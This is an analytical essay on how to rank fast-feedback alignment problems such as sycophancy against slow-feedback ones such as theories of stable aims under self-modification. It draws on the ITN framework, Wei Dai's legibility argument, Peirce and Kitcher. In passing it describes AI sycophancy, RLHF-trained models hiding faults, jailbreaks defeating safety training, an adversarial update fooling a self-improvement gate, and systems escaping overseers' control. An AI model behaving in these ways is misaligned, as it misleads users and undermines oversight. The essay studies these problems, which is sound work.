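# Importance and marginal tractability in ranking fast-feedback and slow-feedback alignment problems

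## The question: which problem should the next researcher work on?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. It includes two kinds of work that can look unrelated. Some researchers repair faults in the chatbots and coding agents that people use today. Others ask what would keep a future system working for people once it could outthink them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) recounts that discussion of alignment grew out of theoretical concern about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, hypothetical systems that would match or far exceed human ability.

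Both kinds of work draw on the same limited supply of researchers and money, so every new researcher or grant raises the question of which to prioritize. Someone can believe that the problems of future systems matter most, and that somebody has to solve them, and still think the next researcher would do more good on a present-day fault. The usual reason is that researchers can tell within days whether work on a present-day fault is succeeding, but may have to wait years to find out with work on future systems.

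### Feedback loops

In a research feedback loop, a researcher tries something, sees how it turned out, and adjusts the next attempt. The length of the loop is the time between an attempt and a result informative enough to guide the next one. A cook seasoning soup has a loop of seconds, while a forester trying a new spacing for oaks has one of decades and may well retire without learning whether it worked.

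In a fast-feedback problem, researchers can test and correct an attempt within days or weeks. This report calls work on such problems "quick-loop work". In a slow-feedback problem, researchers must wait years for evidence about an attempt, or until systems that do not yet exist are built. Many problems fall in between, and a slow problem can become a fast one if somebody invents a good test for it.

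Slow feedback and hard-to-read feedback often occur in the same problem, but a problem can have one without the other. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, write about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy" research tasks, where a reviewer's judgment is too unreliable to catch the errors. One of their examples is drawing the right conclusion about alignment from experiments that only measured a stand-in for it. A researcher can finish that reasoning today without anyone being able to tell whether it is right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about research that people can check through empirical feedback loops, formal methods (roughly, mathematical proof), or a combination.

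### A fast problem: sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to bend its answers towards what the user seems to believe, whether or not the user is right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists methods for measuring and preventing sycophancy among its priorities for mental health and consumer protection, because a sycophantic model can reinforce a user's harmful beliefs.

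Feedback on sycophancy is fast because researchers can measure it. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) presents a model with the same content in wording that leans towards agreement and in wording that leans against it, then measures how far the model's agreement shifts. Because the content stays fixed, the shift must come from the wording. This measure made it possible to compare remedies. Telling models not to be sycophantic gave moderate reductions and sometimes backfired, while having them consider what they would answer under the opposite suggestion worked much better.

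For a much faster version of the same loop, take the experiment that Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set up. Their researchers are AI agents, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, and they work on ten faults, one at a time, with sycophancy among them. An agent proposes a training method, trains a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and hands the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator scores it on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

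share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Suppose the untrained model holds to the truth in 60% of the test cases and the trained model in 80%. The method has then closed 0.2 / 0.4, or half, of the gap to 100%. The evaluator combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.2. A share of zero on any benchmark makes the score zero, so an agent gains nothing by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that significantly damages the model's general abilities.

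The agent then reads its result, along with those of four other agents working on the same fault, and tries again. This continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. Chen and colleagues point out that runs this short let an agent try hundreds of ideas, but that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. A high score is therefore good evidence about the fault, but it doesn't prove the fault is gone.

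### A slow problem: stable aims

The slow example is a theory of whether an AI system's aims stay stable once the system is more capable than its overseers. A system might help write its next version, which helps write another, and so on. People might examine the original and be satisfied with its aims, but ten versions later be unable to follow the system's work in detail. A theory of stable aims would give the conditions under which the latest version still has the aims they were satisfied with.

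Abram Demski works on a formal version of this in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed reasoners are and how they behave. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) describes a "predecessor" agent that can modify a "successor", usually itself at a later time. A set of properties "tiles" if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change it. If a safety constraint tiles, the agent will keep it even when it could remove it. Demski says that if the agent would remove the constraint given the chance, its builders are in effect fighting it and have to make sure it never gets that chance. He hopes that humans could also use a sufficiently realistic version of the mathematics to work out when they can justifiably trust an AI system.

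Trusting a more capable agent is hard because nobody can predict its every action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term "Vingean reflection" for trusting that a future self is applying its intelligence to the right goals without knowing exactly what it will do. Two simple ways of achieving this fail. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are logically inconsistent. Agents that trust their future selves for no reason tend to be consistent but can put off a task forever, since there is always a later self to do it.

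Feedback on this problem is slow mostly because the theory concerns systems that surpass their overseers in general capability, and nobody yet has such a system to test it on. Weaker systems are an imperfect substitute. Demski explains in his mentor profile for the MATS research fellowship (*Abram Demski*) that intelligent agents can break an otherwise reliable empirical pattern, often on purpose, so observations of them are hard to generalise.

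His *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) gives an idea of the pace of this work. In a 2024 paper he treated self-modification as a special class of action, with known effects and no chance of failure. In a 2025 paper he treated every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. He calls the later paper an incremental improvement. It makes the model more realistic, but no one has yet tested either version on the kind of system it describes.

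*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an automatic check could keep a self-improving system on course. The check is a gate, a program that looks at a current agent and a proposed update and always either accepts or rejects the update. No gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any gate, someone could write an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate's verdict on that update would be wrong.

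Developers can restore a guarantee by limiting each test to a fixed amount of computation and the candidates to a finite list, but the guarantee then covers only the score that the limited test measures. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises and the true score falls at every step. They designed the chain to do this, so it isn't evidence of how often ordinary training would do the same. But it does show that a developer could get fast feedback, testing and correcting against the measured score every half hour, without learning that the true score was falling.

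Moser and colleagues also supply a version of their main proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. So theorists can find out quickly whether a proof is valid. But stable aims are still a slow-feedback problem, because it takes a long time to learn whether real AI systems resemble the model closely enough for the theorem to be useful.

### Thinking at the margin

Thinking at the margin means asking what one more researcher, year of work or grant would add, given what everybody else is already doing. *Thinking at the margin*, an explainer from effective altruism (a movement of people who try to do the most good with limited resources), gives a simple example. A thousand people have worked on a problem and each has produced 10 units of value, but one more person would add only 5. A newcomer deciding whether to join them should use the 5, because the average of 10 describes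 only the work already done.

The next researcher usually adds less than earlier ones did because returns diminish, for instance when earlier researchers have already done the easiest work. The next researcher can also add more, if a field needs a certain number of people before anything gets done. Either way, the problem that should get the most resources in total may be a poor place to add more if it already has plenty.

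A marginal judgment starts from the people and organisations now at work. *EAs forgot what marginal means* criticises people in effective altruism who declare some future inevitable and then work out their "marginal" choice from there. It calls this speculation, which may be worth doing but is a different exercise. The criticism matters especially for slow problems. Someone who steers newcomers away from the theory of stable aims on the grounds that AI systems will surely finish it later is relying on a forecast instead of the present state of the field, and that forecast may be good but needs its own defence.

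### The argument

The case for sending the next researcher to a fast problem, even if the slow ones matter more, has four premises.

1. Slow-feedback problems carry most of the risk.
2. The next unit of effort should go where it adds most, not where the problem is largest.
3. Slow feedback lowers what a unit of effort adds.
4. That loss outweighs the greater importance of slow-feedback problems and the smaller number of people at work on them.

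*Conclusion:* the next unit of effort should go to fast-feedback problems.

Premise 1 is a concession and doesn't support the conclusion. If it were false, the conclusion would be easier to reach, because the loss in premise 4 would have less importance to outweigh. The premise is included because the argument is surprising only if the slow problems are more important.

Premise 2 is nearly a truism if "adds" covers everything of value, but people who accept it can still disagree about what to count. For example, a theory of stable aims might have option value (the value of keeping a later choice open) even if it is never finished, and leaving this out would make the theory look worse than it is.

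Premise 3 may be right as a rule of thumb, but it could fail for a particular problem, such as one where a careful person can make a lot of progress by reasoning before any evidence comes in.

Premise 4 compares sizes, and it is a much stronger claim than premise 3. The marginal value of a researcher is the importance of the problem times the share of it that the researcher solves. If slow feedback cut that share in half but the slow problem were ten times as important, a researcher would still add five times as much value by working on the slow problem. The share also depends on how many people already work on the problem, because a newcomer usually solves more of it when there are few others.

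Demski, for example, could grant premise 3 and reject premise 4. He says that tiling results are far from offering concrete, non-obvious advice about real systems. He also says that extremely few people work on them directly, and that more should.

### Two readings of "less effort"

"More people should work on this" and "this deserves less effort" may both be true of the same problem, because "less effort" can mean two things.

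The claim that slow problems deserve less effort can be read in two ways. On the field-share reading, it means that slow problems should get fewer researchers than fast ones if someone could assign the whole field from scratch. On the next-researcher reading, it means that the next researcher should work on a fast problem if everyone else keeps working on what they already do. The argument above is about the next researcher and doesn't settle how the whole field should ideally be divided.

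The two readings can have different answers. Imagine a hundred alignment researchers whose best possible arrangement would put 70 on fast problems and 30 on slow ones. Slow problems should get the smaller share of this field, but if the actual split is 98 to 2, the next researcher should probably work on a slow problem, and so should a fair number after that. Now suppose the best arrangement is 30 on fast problems and 70 on slow ones, and the actual split is 10 to 90. The next researcher should then probably work on a fast problem, even though slow problems should get most of the field. How much the two answers differ in practice depends on how quickly returns diminish for each kind of problem, which takes some arithmetic to work out.

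The answer for the next researcher is also temporary, because each person who acts on it changes the field a little. *EAs forgot what marginal means* describes "marginal" as nearly the opposite of "best for everyone to do". The same advice given to a thousand newcomers at once could easily be bad advice for most of them.

Researchers also differ in how well they suit a problem. According to the mentor profile at MATS, applicants should be able to read and write mathematical proofs, and their fit is roughly their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. The argument is about a typical next researcher, so someone with a great deal of both skills might reasonably work on stable aims even if the argument is sound.

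## Importance: what makes a problem matter most, and whether slow feedback is a sign of it

The importance of a problem is how much good solving all of it would do. We can estimate this by comparing a future in which somebody has solved the problem with one that is otherwise the same. A problem's difficulty doesn't affect its importance. A treatment that stopped ageing would do the same good whether it was easy or nearly impossible to discover.

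The estimate of a problem's importance depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Sycophancy is a fairly small problem if it means sycophancy in this year's chatbots, but a large one if it covers every AI system anyone will ever build. Widening the definition raises the problem's importance but shrinks the share of it that one researcher can solve. These changes cancel out, because the researcher still does the same amount of good. They don't cancel if someone takes the importance from the broad definition and the share from the narrow one. This mistake is easy to make because people often describe a slow-feedback problem by everything at stake, such as keeping superintelligent systems safe, and a fast-feedback problem by the particular fault in front of them.

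### Hamming's definition

The mathematician Richard Hamming used the word "important" differently in *You and Your Research* (1986). He said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity are not important problems because "we do not have an attack", meaning a reasonable way to go about solving them. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on them during his thirty years there, though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any amount of money.

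This is good advice about what to work on, but it leads to double counting in a calculation. Suppose solving problem A would be worth 100 units and the next researcher would solve 1% of it. Solving problem B would be worth 1,000 units, but the next researcher would solve only 0.1% of it. Either way, the researcher adds 1 unit. Now suppose somebody who uses "important" as Hamming did lowers B's importance to 100 because the attack on it is ten times weaker. Multiplying by 0.1% gives 0.1, so B looks ten times worse than A. This counts the weak attack twice, once in the importance and again in the share solved. The mistake always works against problems that are hard to make progress on, so it would unfairly favour fast-feedback problems wherever slow feedback makes progress harder.

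Hamming also uses "important" in the other sense. A little later in the talk, he says that most great scientists keep in mind between 10 and 20 important problems that they are still looking for a way to attack. When a new idea bears on one of them, they drop everything else and pursue it. By his stricter definition, those problems would not be important until the idea arrived. It is simpler to say that antigravity is enormously important, but that one more physicist would make almost no progress on it and should work on something else.

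### Why slow problems might carry most of the risk

The simplest argument for premise 1, that slow-feedback problems carry most of the risk, is that more capable AI systems can do more damage. A sycophantic chatbot can reinforce a harmful belief, but a system that its overseers could no longer control might do irreversible damage. Such a system doesn't exist yet, so researchers have to wait for evidence about how to keep it safe. If this is right, importance and slow feedback go together because both come from the capability of future systems. Slow feedback alone doesn't make a problem important. For example, a paint manufacturer may have to wait fifty years to learn whether a colour fades, but very little depends on the answer.

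Slow problems could also come to account for most of the risk because people solve the fast ones first. A field might start with 50 fast problems and 50 slow ones, all equally important, and after ten years have solved 40 of the fast ones but only 5 of the slow ones. Slow problems would then make up 45 of the 55 still open and account for 82% of the remaining risk. New models also bring new fast problems, which would make the effect smaller. But the next researcher has to choose an individual problem, and Premise 1 could be true of slow problems as a group even if no individual slow problem is more important than a fast one.

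The importance of a slow problem is also harder to know, because a prediction that a future system will fail in a certain way may take years to check. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He accepts that people can make reasonable arguments about how RLHF will eventually fail, but says they can learn more by building the system and studying it. He thinks the uncertainties are huge and that the safety community takes weak arguments too seriously.

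A weak argument can still justify some work if the stakes are high enough. If solving a problem would be worth 1,000 units provided the danger is real, and there is a one-in-five chance that it is, the expected importance is 200. That might still exceed the figure for a well-documented fault in current chatbots, but it is a fifth of what someone who took the danger for granted would use. Experts' importance scores are also forecasts of this kind.

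### Dai's argument about deployment

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, gives a different reason to think that the most familiar problems aren't the ones that matter most. He calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and government policymakers can readily understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure to them, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. He grants that legibility is a spectrum.

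1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. Solving an understood problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Obscure problems don't hold deployment back, because the people who decide don't see them.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the obscure problems.

For someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent), work on understood problems therefore has low or even negative value. Work on obscure problems has much higher value, if tractability and everything else are equal.

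Here is an example of how this could happen, with invented numbers. Suppose leaders refuse to release a system that would help terrorists build a biological weapon, and researchers need ten years to stop it from doing so. Other researchers are working on an obscure problem from Dai's list, the risk that the power AI gives people will corrupt their values. Each year before release raises their chance of solving it in time by 5 percentage points. If extra researchers join the weapons work and finish it in eight years, release comes two years sooner, and the chance of solving the obscure problem in time falls by 10 percentage points. Nobody is safer from biological weapons, because the leaders would have waited for the fix anyway.

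Dai applies the same reasoning to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that now tries to persuade the public and policymakers that AI is dangerous. He thinks MIRI focuses too much on a takeover by misaligned AI. If somebody found a way to align AI systems, he argues, the public would see no further reason to hold them back, even though many obscure problems would remain.

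### Making an obscure problem understood

Dai thinks making an obscure problem understood is almost as good as solving it. Once leaders understand a problem, they have a reason to delay deployment until somebody solves it. In the example above, they would hold the system back beyond eight or ten years if the corrupting effects of power were still an open problem, so researchers would have as long as they needed.

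He also thinks it is better than trying to solve the obscure problem directly, because a direct attempt will probably fail, and a solution may never be used in a deployed system if the people in charge don't see what it is for. In a reply under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, he says philosophers should mostly explain the philosophical problems of AI safety to other people, because trying to solve those problems directly is very hard and probably not the best use of their time.

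A commenter compares this to research on ageing. The commenter suggests that someone working on ageing full time should find out which proposed root cause is correct and look for the easiest experiments, perhaps on yeast, that would convince other biologists, before anyone tries to develop a drug. Such an experiment would also shorten the feedback loop, because other biologists could use it to test their own ideas.

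Dai doubts that explaining the problems will be enough. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025) lists the ones he has tried to explain, including the possibilities that human morality is largely a product of status games and that short pauses in AI development do surprisingly little good. He feels some hopelessness about making all of them clear to the people who matter. Future AI advisers might explain them better, but only if they are good at philosophy, and he considers making them so another obscure problem. He suggests it may be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably serious problems they can't see, so that they stop treating a short list of known problems as permission to go ahead.

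The value of explaining a problem also depends on how much leaders would come to understand without help. One commenter on Dai's original post expects that many researchers who work on present-day systems disagree with Dai mainly about this. They may think that problems become obvious to everyone as AI grows more capable, and that this has been happening since the release of ChatGPT. If they are right, explaining a problem early is less useful, and having a solution ready when leaders ask for one is more useful.

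### Would leaders really wait?

The argument depends on what one commenter calls "the halt assumption", that decision-makers will hold AI back if they can see unsolved alignment problems. To see how much depends on it, go back to the example and let *w* be the chance that leaders wait for the weapons fix. If they don't wait, suppose they release the system after eight years whatever its state. The extra researchers then do a lot of good, because the fix is ready in time and otherwise wouldn't have been. On balance,

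expected benefit of the extra work = (1 − *w*) × (harm from releasing with the weapons problem open) − *w* × 0.1 × (harm from releasing with the obscure problem open)

The 0.1 is the 10-point drop in the chance of solving the obscure problem in time. If the two harms are equal, the extra work does good on balance unless *w* is above about 91%. If the harm from the obscure problem is ten times as great, the threshold falls to 50%. So Dai's conclusion requires leaders to be fairly careful, though not perfectly so, or the obscure problems to be much worse.

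Several commenters in 2025 doubted that leaders are that careful. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

A third commenter discussed the case that had given Dai the idea. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers working on alignment, so he had wondered why it bothered him that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do that. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and that without Carlsmith the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

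Governments may not make companies wait either. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that SB 53, a California law with fairly light transparency requirements for AI companies, didn't pass until September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT came out. By then Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was predicting powerful AI within one or two years.

These examples are better evidence about the systems of that time than about more dangerous ones. As another commenter says, the releases so far weren't that dangerous, and leaders who aren't deterred by an embarrassing chatbot might still stop for something worse.

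Dai replies that anyone who doubts the halt assumption can replace "legible" problems with problems that are likely to delay deployment. The argument then works but covers far fewer problems. His examples are political bias that xAI dislikes ("wokeness"), models that openly say they want to exterminate humanity, and models that help terrorists on request. A company might understand sycophancy and release a sycophantic model anyway. Work on sycophancy would then improve the model without bringing its release forward, so the argument would give no reason against that work.

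### Obscure problems and slow problems

Even if Dai is right about obscure problems, premise 1 is about problems with slow feedback, and an obscure problem can have fairly fast feedback. For example, Dai's list includes AI systems unintentionally manipulating people. Researchers could measure some of this within weeks by asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot.

Preventing biological weapons has the opposite combination. Leaders understand why an AI system shouldn't help terrorists build them. Testers can find out in an afternoon whether a model refuses a list of dangerous requests, but it might take years to learn whether its safeguards would stop a patient, well-funded group, and waiting for a real attempt would be dangerous.

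Obscurity and slow feedback overlap. Commenters on Dai's post distinguish four reasons a problem may be obscure: it affects only future systems, it takes a long chain of reasoning to understand, people hold a false assumption about current systems, or it is emotionally or politically inconvenient. Only the first reason requires the problem to have slow feedback. Dai's argument therefore supports premise 1 for problems that are both obscure and slow, but gives no reason to rank a slow problem highly if leaders already understand it.

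Obscurity also doesn't prove that a problem is important. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed Dai in 2026, describes illegible problems as "crucially important issues that aren't on almost anyone's radar", which makes them important by definition. Dai defines them only by who fails to understand them, and a problem can be hard to understand because it has little substance.

The commenter who raised the halt assumption suspects that many neglected problems are "neglected for good reason". The problems that leaders understand may really be the important ones, in which case Dai would be drawing scarce researchers into fruitless speculation. The commenter doesn't claim that this is so, but asks for concrete examples. Dai had left them out on purpose, because people tend to dismiss examples of obscure problems as not real problems. He replies with links to a list of philosophical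 problems in alignment and to a philosopher who thinks they are important but sees little interest in them among AI researchers. This shows that people can neglect a problem that an informed person takes seriously, but it isn't much evidence about how important the problems are. Somebody would have to argue for the importance of each one separately.

### Fast problems as steps towards slow ones

A fast-feedback problem may matter partly because solving it helps with a slow-feedback one. Dai reports a version of this argument from Christiano, in which some obscure problems can't be solved until better-understood ones are. On this view, researchers may need to align current systems before they can align much more capable ones, so it was worth working on RLHF to build knowledge and skills. Christiano writes in his own post that most fields make progress by solving real problems one at a time.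 He adds that few people will support research on a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has yet implemented RLHF or observed the flaw.

Suppose that fixing a fault in current models, a fast-feedback problem, is worth 20 units for its own sake and also raises the chance of solving a later, slow-feedback problem, worth 1,000 units, by 5 percentage points. The second effect is worth 50 units, so the full importance of the fast-feedback problem is 70. Leaving out that effect would undervalue the problem by more than two-thirds.

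Dai answers the prerequisite argument in two ways. He questions how much the later problem depends on the earlier one and how promising the existing approaches to the later problem are. He would also ask Christiano whether there are problems even more obscure than aligning highly capable systems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. This second answer turns to problems where the prerequisite argument may not apply, so it doesn't refute the argument. For example, RLHF may teach researchers a lot about training more capable systems but very little about whether power would corrupt the people who control them. Anyone who claims that work on a fast-feedback problem will help with a slow-feedback one should be able to say which result would carry over.

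Dai makes similar allowances for individual researchers. In a comment under *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he says that alignment work at AI companies is "almost by definition" work on legible problems. He would make exceptions for people who can explain why their work is different or is worth doing anyway, and for people who help their colleagues understand obscure problems. He hopes Carlsmith will do more to help colleagues at Anthropic understand such problems.

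### When success does harm

A complete solution to a real problem is good almost by definition. But researchers usually produce partial solutions, and other people decide how to use them, so an agenda can succeed and leave the world worse off. Dai argues that this happens because leaders respond to the success by deploying sooner.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that the way people make progress on understood problems often makes the obscure problems themselves worse. He isn't very worried that this progress will make leaders overconfident. His central example is RLHF. One possible mechanism is that people reward answers that look good to them, and the model learns to hide a fault instead of losing it. If Wentworth is right, this harm occurs whether or not leaders would have waited, so doubts about the halt assumption don't answer his objection.

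Wentworth is suspicious of Dai's version because it follows the familiar pattern of opposing a clear improvement because other people might respond badly to it. The standard reply is "good things are good". Dai answers that the case against making AI more capable follows the same pattern, since even a very capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thinks the two cases differ in degree, because people who build more capable systems are directly building something dangerous.

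Dai also accepts an awkward consequence of his reasoning, that direct work on an obscure problem can go from helpful to harmful as soon as people understand the problem, if other obscure problems remain. He advises researchers to be ready to change direction when this happens. But some obscure problem will probably always remain, so the advice would count against solving almost anything that leaders are waiting for. Whether it should in a particular case again depends on how likely leaders are to wait and how bad the remaining problems are.

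Work on an understood problem could also delay deployment. One commenter gives the example of research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. If attacks keep getting past defences, policymakers may become more cautious.

Unlike expected value, an importance score measures only how much is at stake, not whether an agenda is likely to do good or harm. Suppose success on an agenda has a 70% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 200 units of harm. Its expected value is 70 − 60 = 10, so an agenda certain to do 30 units of good is the better choice. If the chance of harm rises to 40%, the expected value falls to 60 − 80 = −20. High tractability then counts against the agenda, because a researcher who completes 5% of it does five times as much expected harm as one who completes 1%.

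## From importance to marginal value: the formula and what it says about shares

Importance measures how much is at stake in a whole problem, but the next researcher will solve only a small part of it. To estimate that part's value, people in effective altruism multiply importance by tractability and neglectedness. *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the method to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 while working for GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the method into a formula in late 2014.

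80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people choosing a career, splits marginal value into three factors because it is hard to estimate directly. Each factor is a ratio:

importance = good done / share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in effort

neglectedness = percentage increase in effort / extra researcher

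When we multiply the three factors, the share solved and the percentage increase in effort cancel, leaving the good done per extra researcher. Suppose solving a whole problem would do 30 units of good, so each 1% is worth 0.3 units. Fifty people work on it, so one more raises the effort by 2%, and each 1% increase in effort solves another 0.1% of the problem. The extra researcher adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.06 units of good. The same calculation works for dollars.

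80,000 Hours also lets people add scores instead of multiplying, with every two extra points on a factor representing a tenfold difference. By its figures, about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to tackling factory farming. Factory farming is therefore over 1,000 times as neglected and should score at least six points more on neglectedness.

### The ideal split and the next researcher

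To compare fields of different sizes, we need to know how progress changes as effort grows. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of research should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, so that each doubling of effort brings about the same progress. A team of 10 needs 10 newcomers to double, and a team of 90 needs 90, so one newcomer is worth much more to the small team. With tractability as the share solved per doubling, this gives

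marginal value ≈ 1.44 × importance × tractability / current number of researchers

The 1.44 converts doublings into small increases. It is the same for every problem, so it drops out of comparisons.

If one more researcher would add more on problem A than on problem B, the field would gain by moving someone from B to A. Such moves stop helping when the marginal values are equal. At that point, the number of researchers on each problem is proportional to its importance times its tractability. Neglectedness does not affect this ideal split, because it only describes where people work now.

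*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Thomas Kwa, 2022) opens with an imaginary conversation that uses this rule. Amy thinks Cause A is 300 times as large in scale as Cause B. Bernard replies that A might be 100 times less tractable, in which case B should get a third as much as A. Kwa doubts that tractability often differs by that much, but he doesn't object to the rule.

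Suppose a slow-feedback problem has an importance of 60 and each doubling of effort solves 2% of it, while a fast-feedback problem has an importance of 20 and each doubling solves 12%. These numbers are invented, but the percentages are not far from those 80,000 Hours gave when it redefined its tractability score in 2017. It suggested that a doubling might reduce the damage from a problem by 10–100% where progress is easy, and might solve only another 1% where progress is slow.

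The products are 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 for the slow problem and 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 for the fast one. If the field has 100 researchers, the ideal split is therefore about 33 on the slow problem and 67 on the fast one. We can compare what the next researcher would add to each problem by dividing its product by the number of people already working on it.

| Researchers now (slow, fast) | Slow: 1.2 / researchers | Fast: 2.4 / researchers | Slow compared with fast |
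|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 90 | 0.120 | 0.027 | 4.5 times as much |
| 33, 67 | 0.036 | 0.036 | about the same |
| 50, 50 | 0.024 | 0.048 | half as much |

The slow problem should get the smaller share of the field even though it is three times as important. But with 10 researchers on the slow problem and 90 on the fast one, the next researcher would add about 4.3 times as much value on the slow problem. This figure allows for the fact that one person is a large addition to a team of ten. If nobody already in the field moved, the next 35 newcomers should all join the slow problem, bringing the numbers to 45 and 90.

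Premise 4 of the argument for fast problems was that slow feedback lowers the value of working on the slow problem by more than its greater importance and neglectedness raise it. In this example, the slow problem is three times as important and a sixth as tractable, so if the two fields are the same size, it is half as good a choice. If the slow problem has 10% of the people and the fast problem has 90%, the slow problem is also nine times as neglected, which makes it 4.5 times as good a choice (3 × 1/6 × 9 = 4.5). Premise 4 is therefore true at 50 to 50 and false at 10 to 90, although only the number of people working on each problem has changed.

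### Peirce's economy of research

The idea of equalising marginal returns in research is much older than effective altruism. The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce set it out in his "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (1879). In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) describes the Note as an economic model for selecting research projects, and thinks it was arguably the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

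Peirce was thinking mainly of measurements, where progress means a smaller margin of error. He defined the "economic urgency" of a study as the usefulness of a slight improvement in accuracy divided by what the improvement would cost. A funder should begin with the most urgent study. Its urgency falls as its results improve, and once it is no more urgent than a second study, the funder should continue both together, adding others in the same way until many equally urgent studies are running. When a promising new problem appears, it should get all the attention until it is no more urgent than the rest.

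Urgency falls as work on a problem proceeds, because early results are useful and take few resources to get. Peirce gave the example of the chemist Wollaston, who made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment in Peirce's day couldn't find anything as interesting.

Past effort counts for even more in Peirce's model than in the modern formula. Doubling the value of an answer doubles its urgency, but doubling the remaining error multiplies its urgency by between 8 and 16. By his equations, a study with ten times as much past spending is between 32 and 100 times less urgent, other things being equal. Under logarithmic returns, it would be only ten times less urgent. Peirce's figures come from the statistics of repeated measurements, so they shouldn't be applied to alignment research, but they show how much the effect of past spending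 depends on the kind of work.

### Kitcher's two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a scientific community should divide itself between rival approaches. In his main example, chemists want to know the structure of a "very important molecule". They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everybody agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses X-rays. Kitcher writes that they "are still working on the problem", and later adds that only model-building could have solved it.

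He gives each method a curve for its chance of success with *n* people working on it:

chance of success = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited workers, and *k* is how quickly it responds to more of them. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the methods can't both succeed, so the community's overall chance is the sum of the two. With *N* chemists in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

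*n* = *N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) / 2*k*

Suppose there are 100 chemists. With unlimited workers, X-rays would have a 60% chance of success and model-building 30%. Let *k* be 0.1, so that the first ten people realise about 63% of a method's potential. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, the community's chance of success is 60%. If 53 use X-rays and 47 build models, it is 89%. In the first case, the chemists are right that X-rays are the better method, but by the time most of them have joined, another person using X-rays adds almost nothing.

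Kitcher then imagines chemists who only want to win a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning, so each chemist's chance is the method's chance divided by the number of people using it. With all 100 on X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance. The first to switch to model-building would have a 2.9% chance. People therefore keep switching until the split is roughly proportional to the promise of the methods, or 67 to 33 here, and the community's chance is still about 89%. Peirce had remarked that the economics are entirely different when someone investigates for personal distinction, but in Kitcher's example, chemists competing for a prize divide themselves between the methods almost as well as a central planner would.

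It might work less well in practice. Kitcher accepts that real scientists don't know these probabilities exactly, and defends the assumption as an ordinary idealisation. The philosopher Michael Weisberg is more critical in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of his research on the subject. He and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes models like Kitcher's behave quite differently.

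### The split depends on the curve

Kitcher's ideal split is also much more even than the proportional rule's. A method that is twice as promising gets only 53 of the 100 chemists, because on his curve either method soon has about as many people as it can use. If returns were logarithmic, a problem with twice the importance times tractability would get 67. So the share each problem should get depends on how returns diminish, as well as on how important and tractable the problems are at their present size.

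Robert Wiblin (2017), in *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it, but you should be less inclined to work on it*, gives an extreme case in which two people disagree about how hard it is to prevent some risk. The optimist thinks each extra person now would be ten times as useful as the pessimist does, but that the 101st would have nothing left to do. The pessimist thinks the 101st would be almost as useful as the first, and so probably wants society to invest about 10,000 times as much in total as the optimist does.

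This could reverse the result of the worked example. If slow-feedback alignment problems are like the pessimist's risk, they may deserve most of the field's effort in the long run and still be a poor choice for the next researcher.

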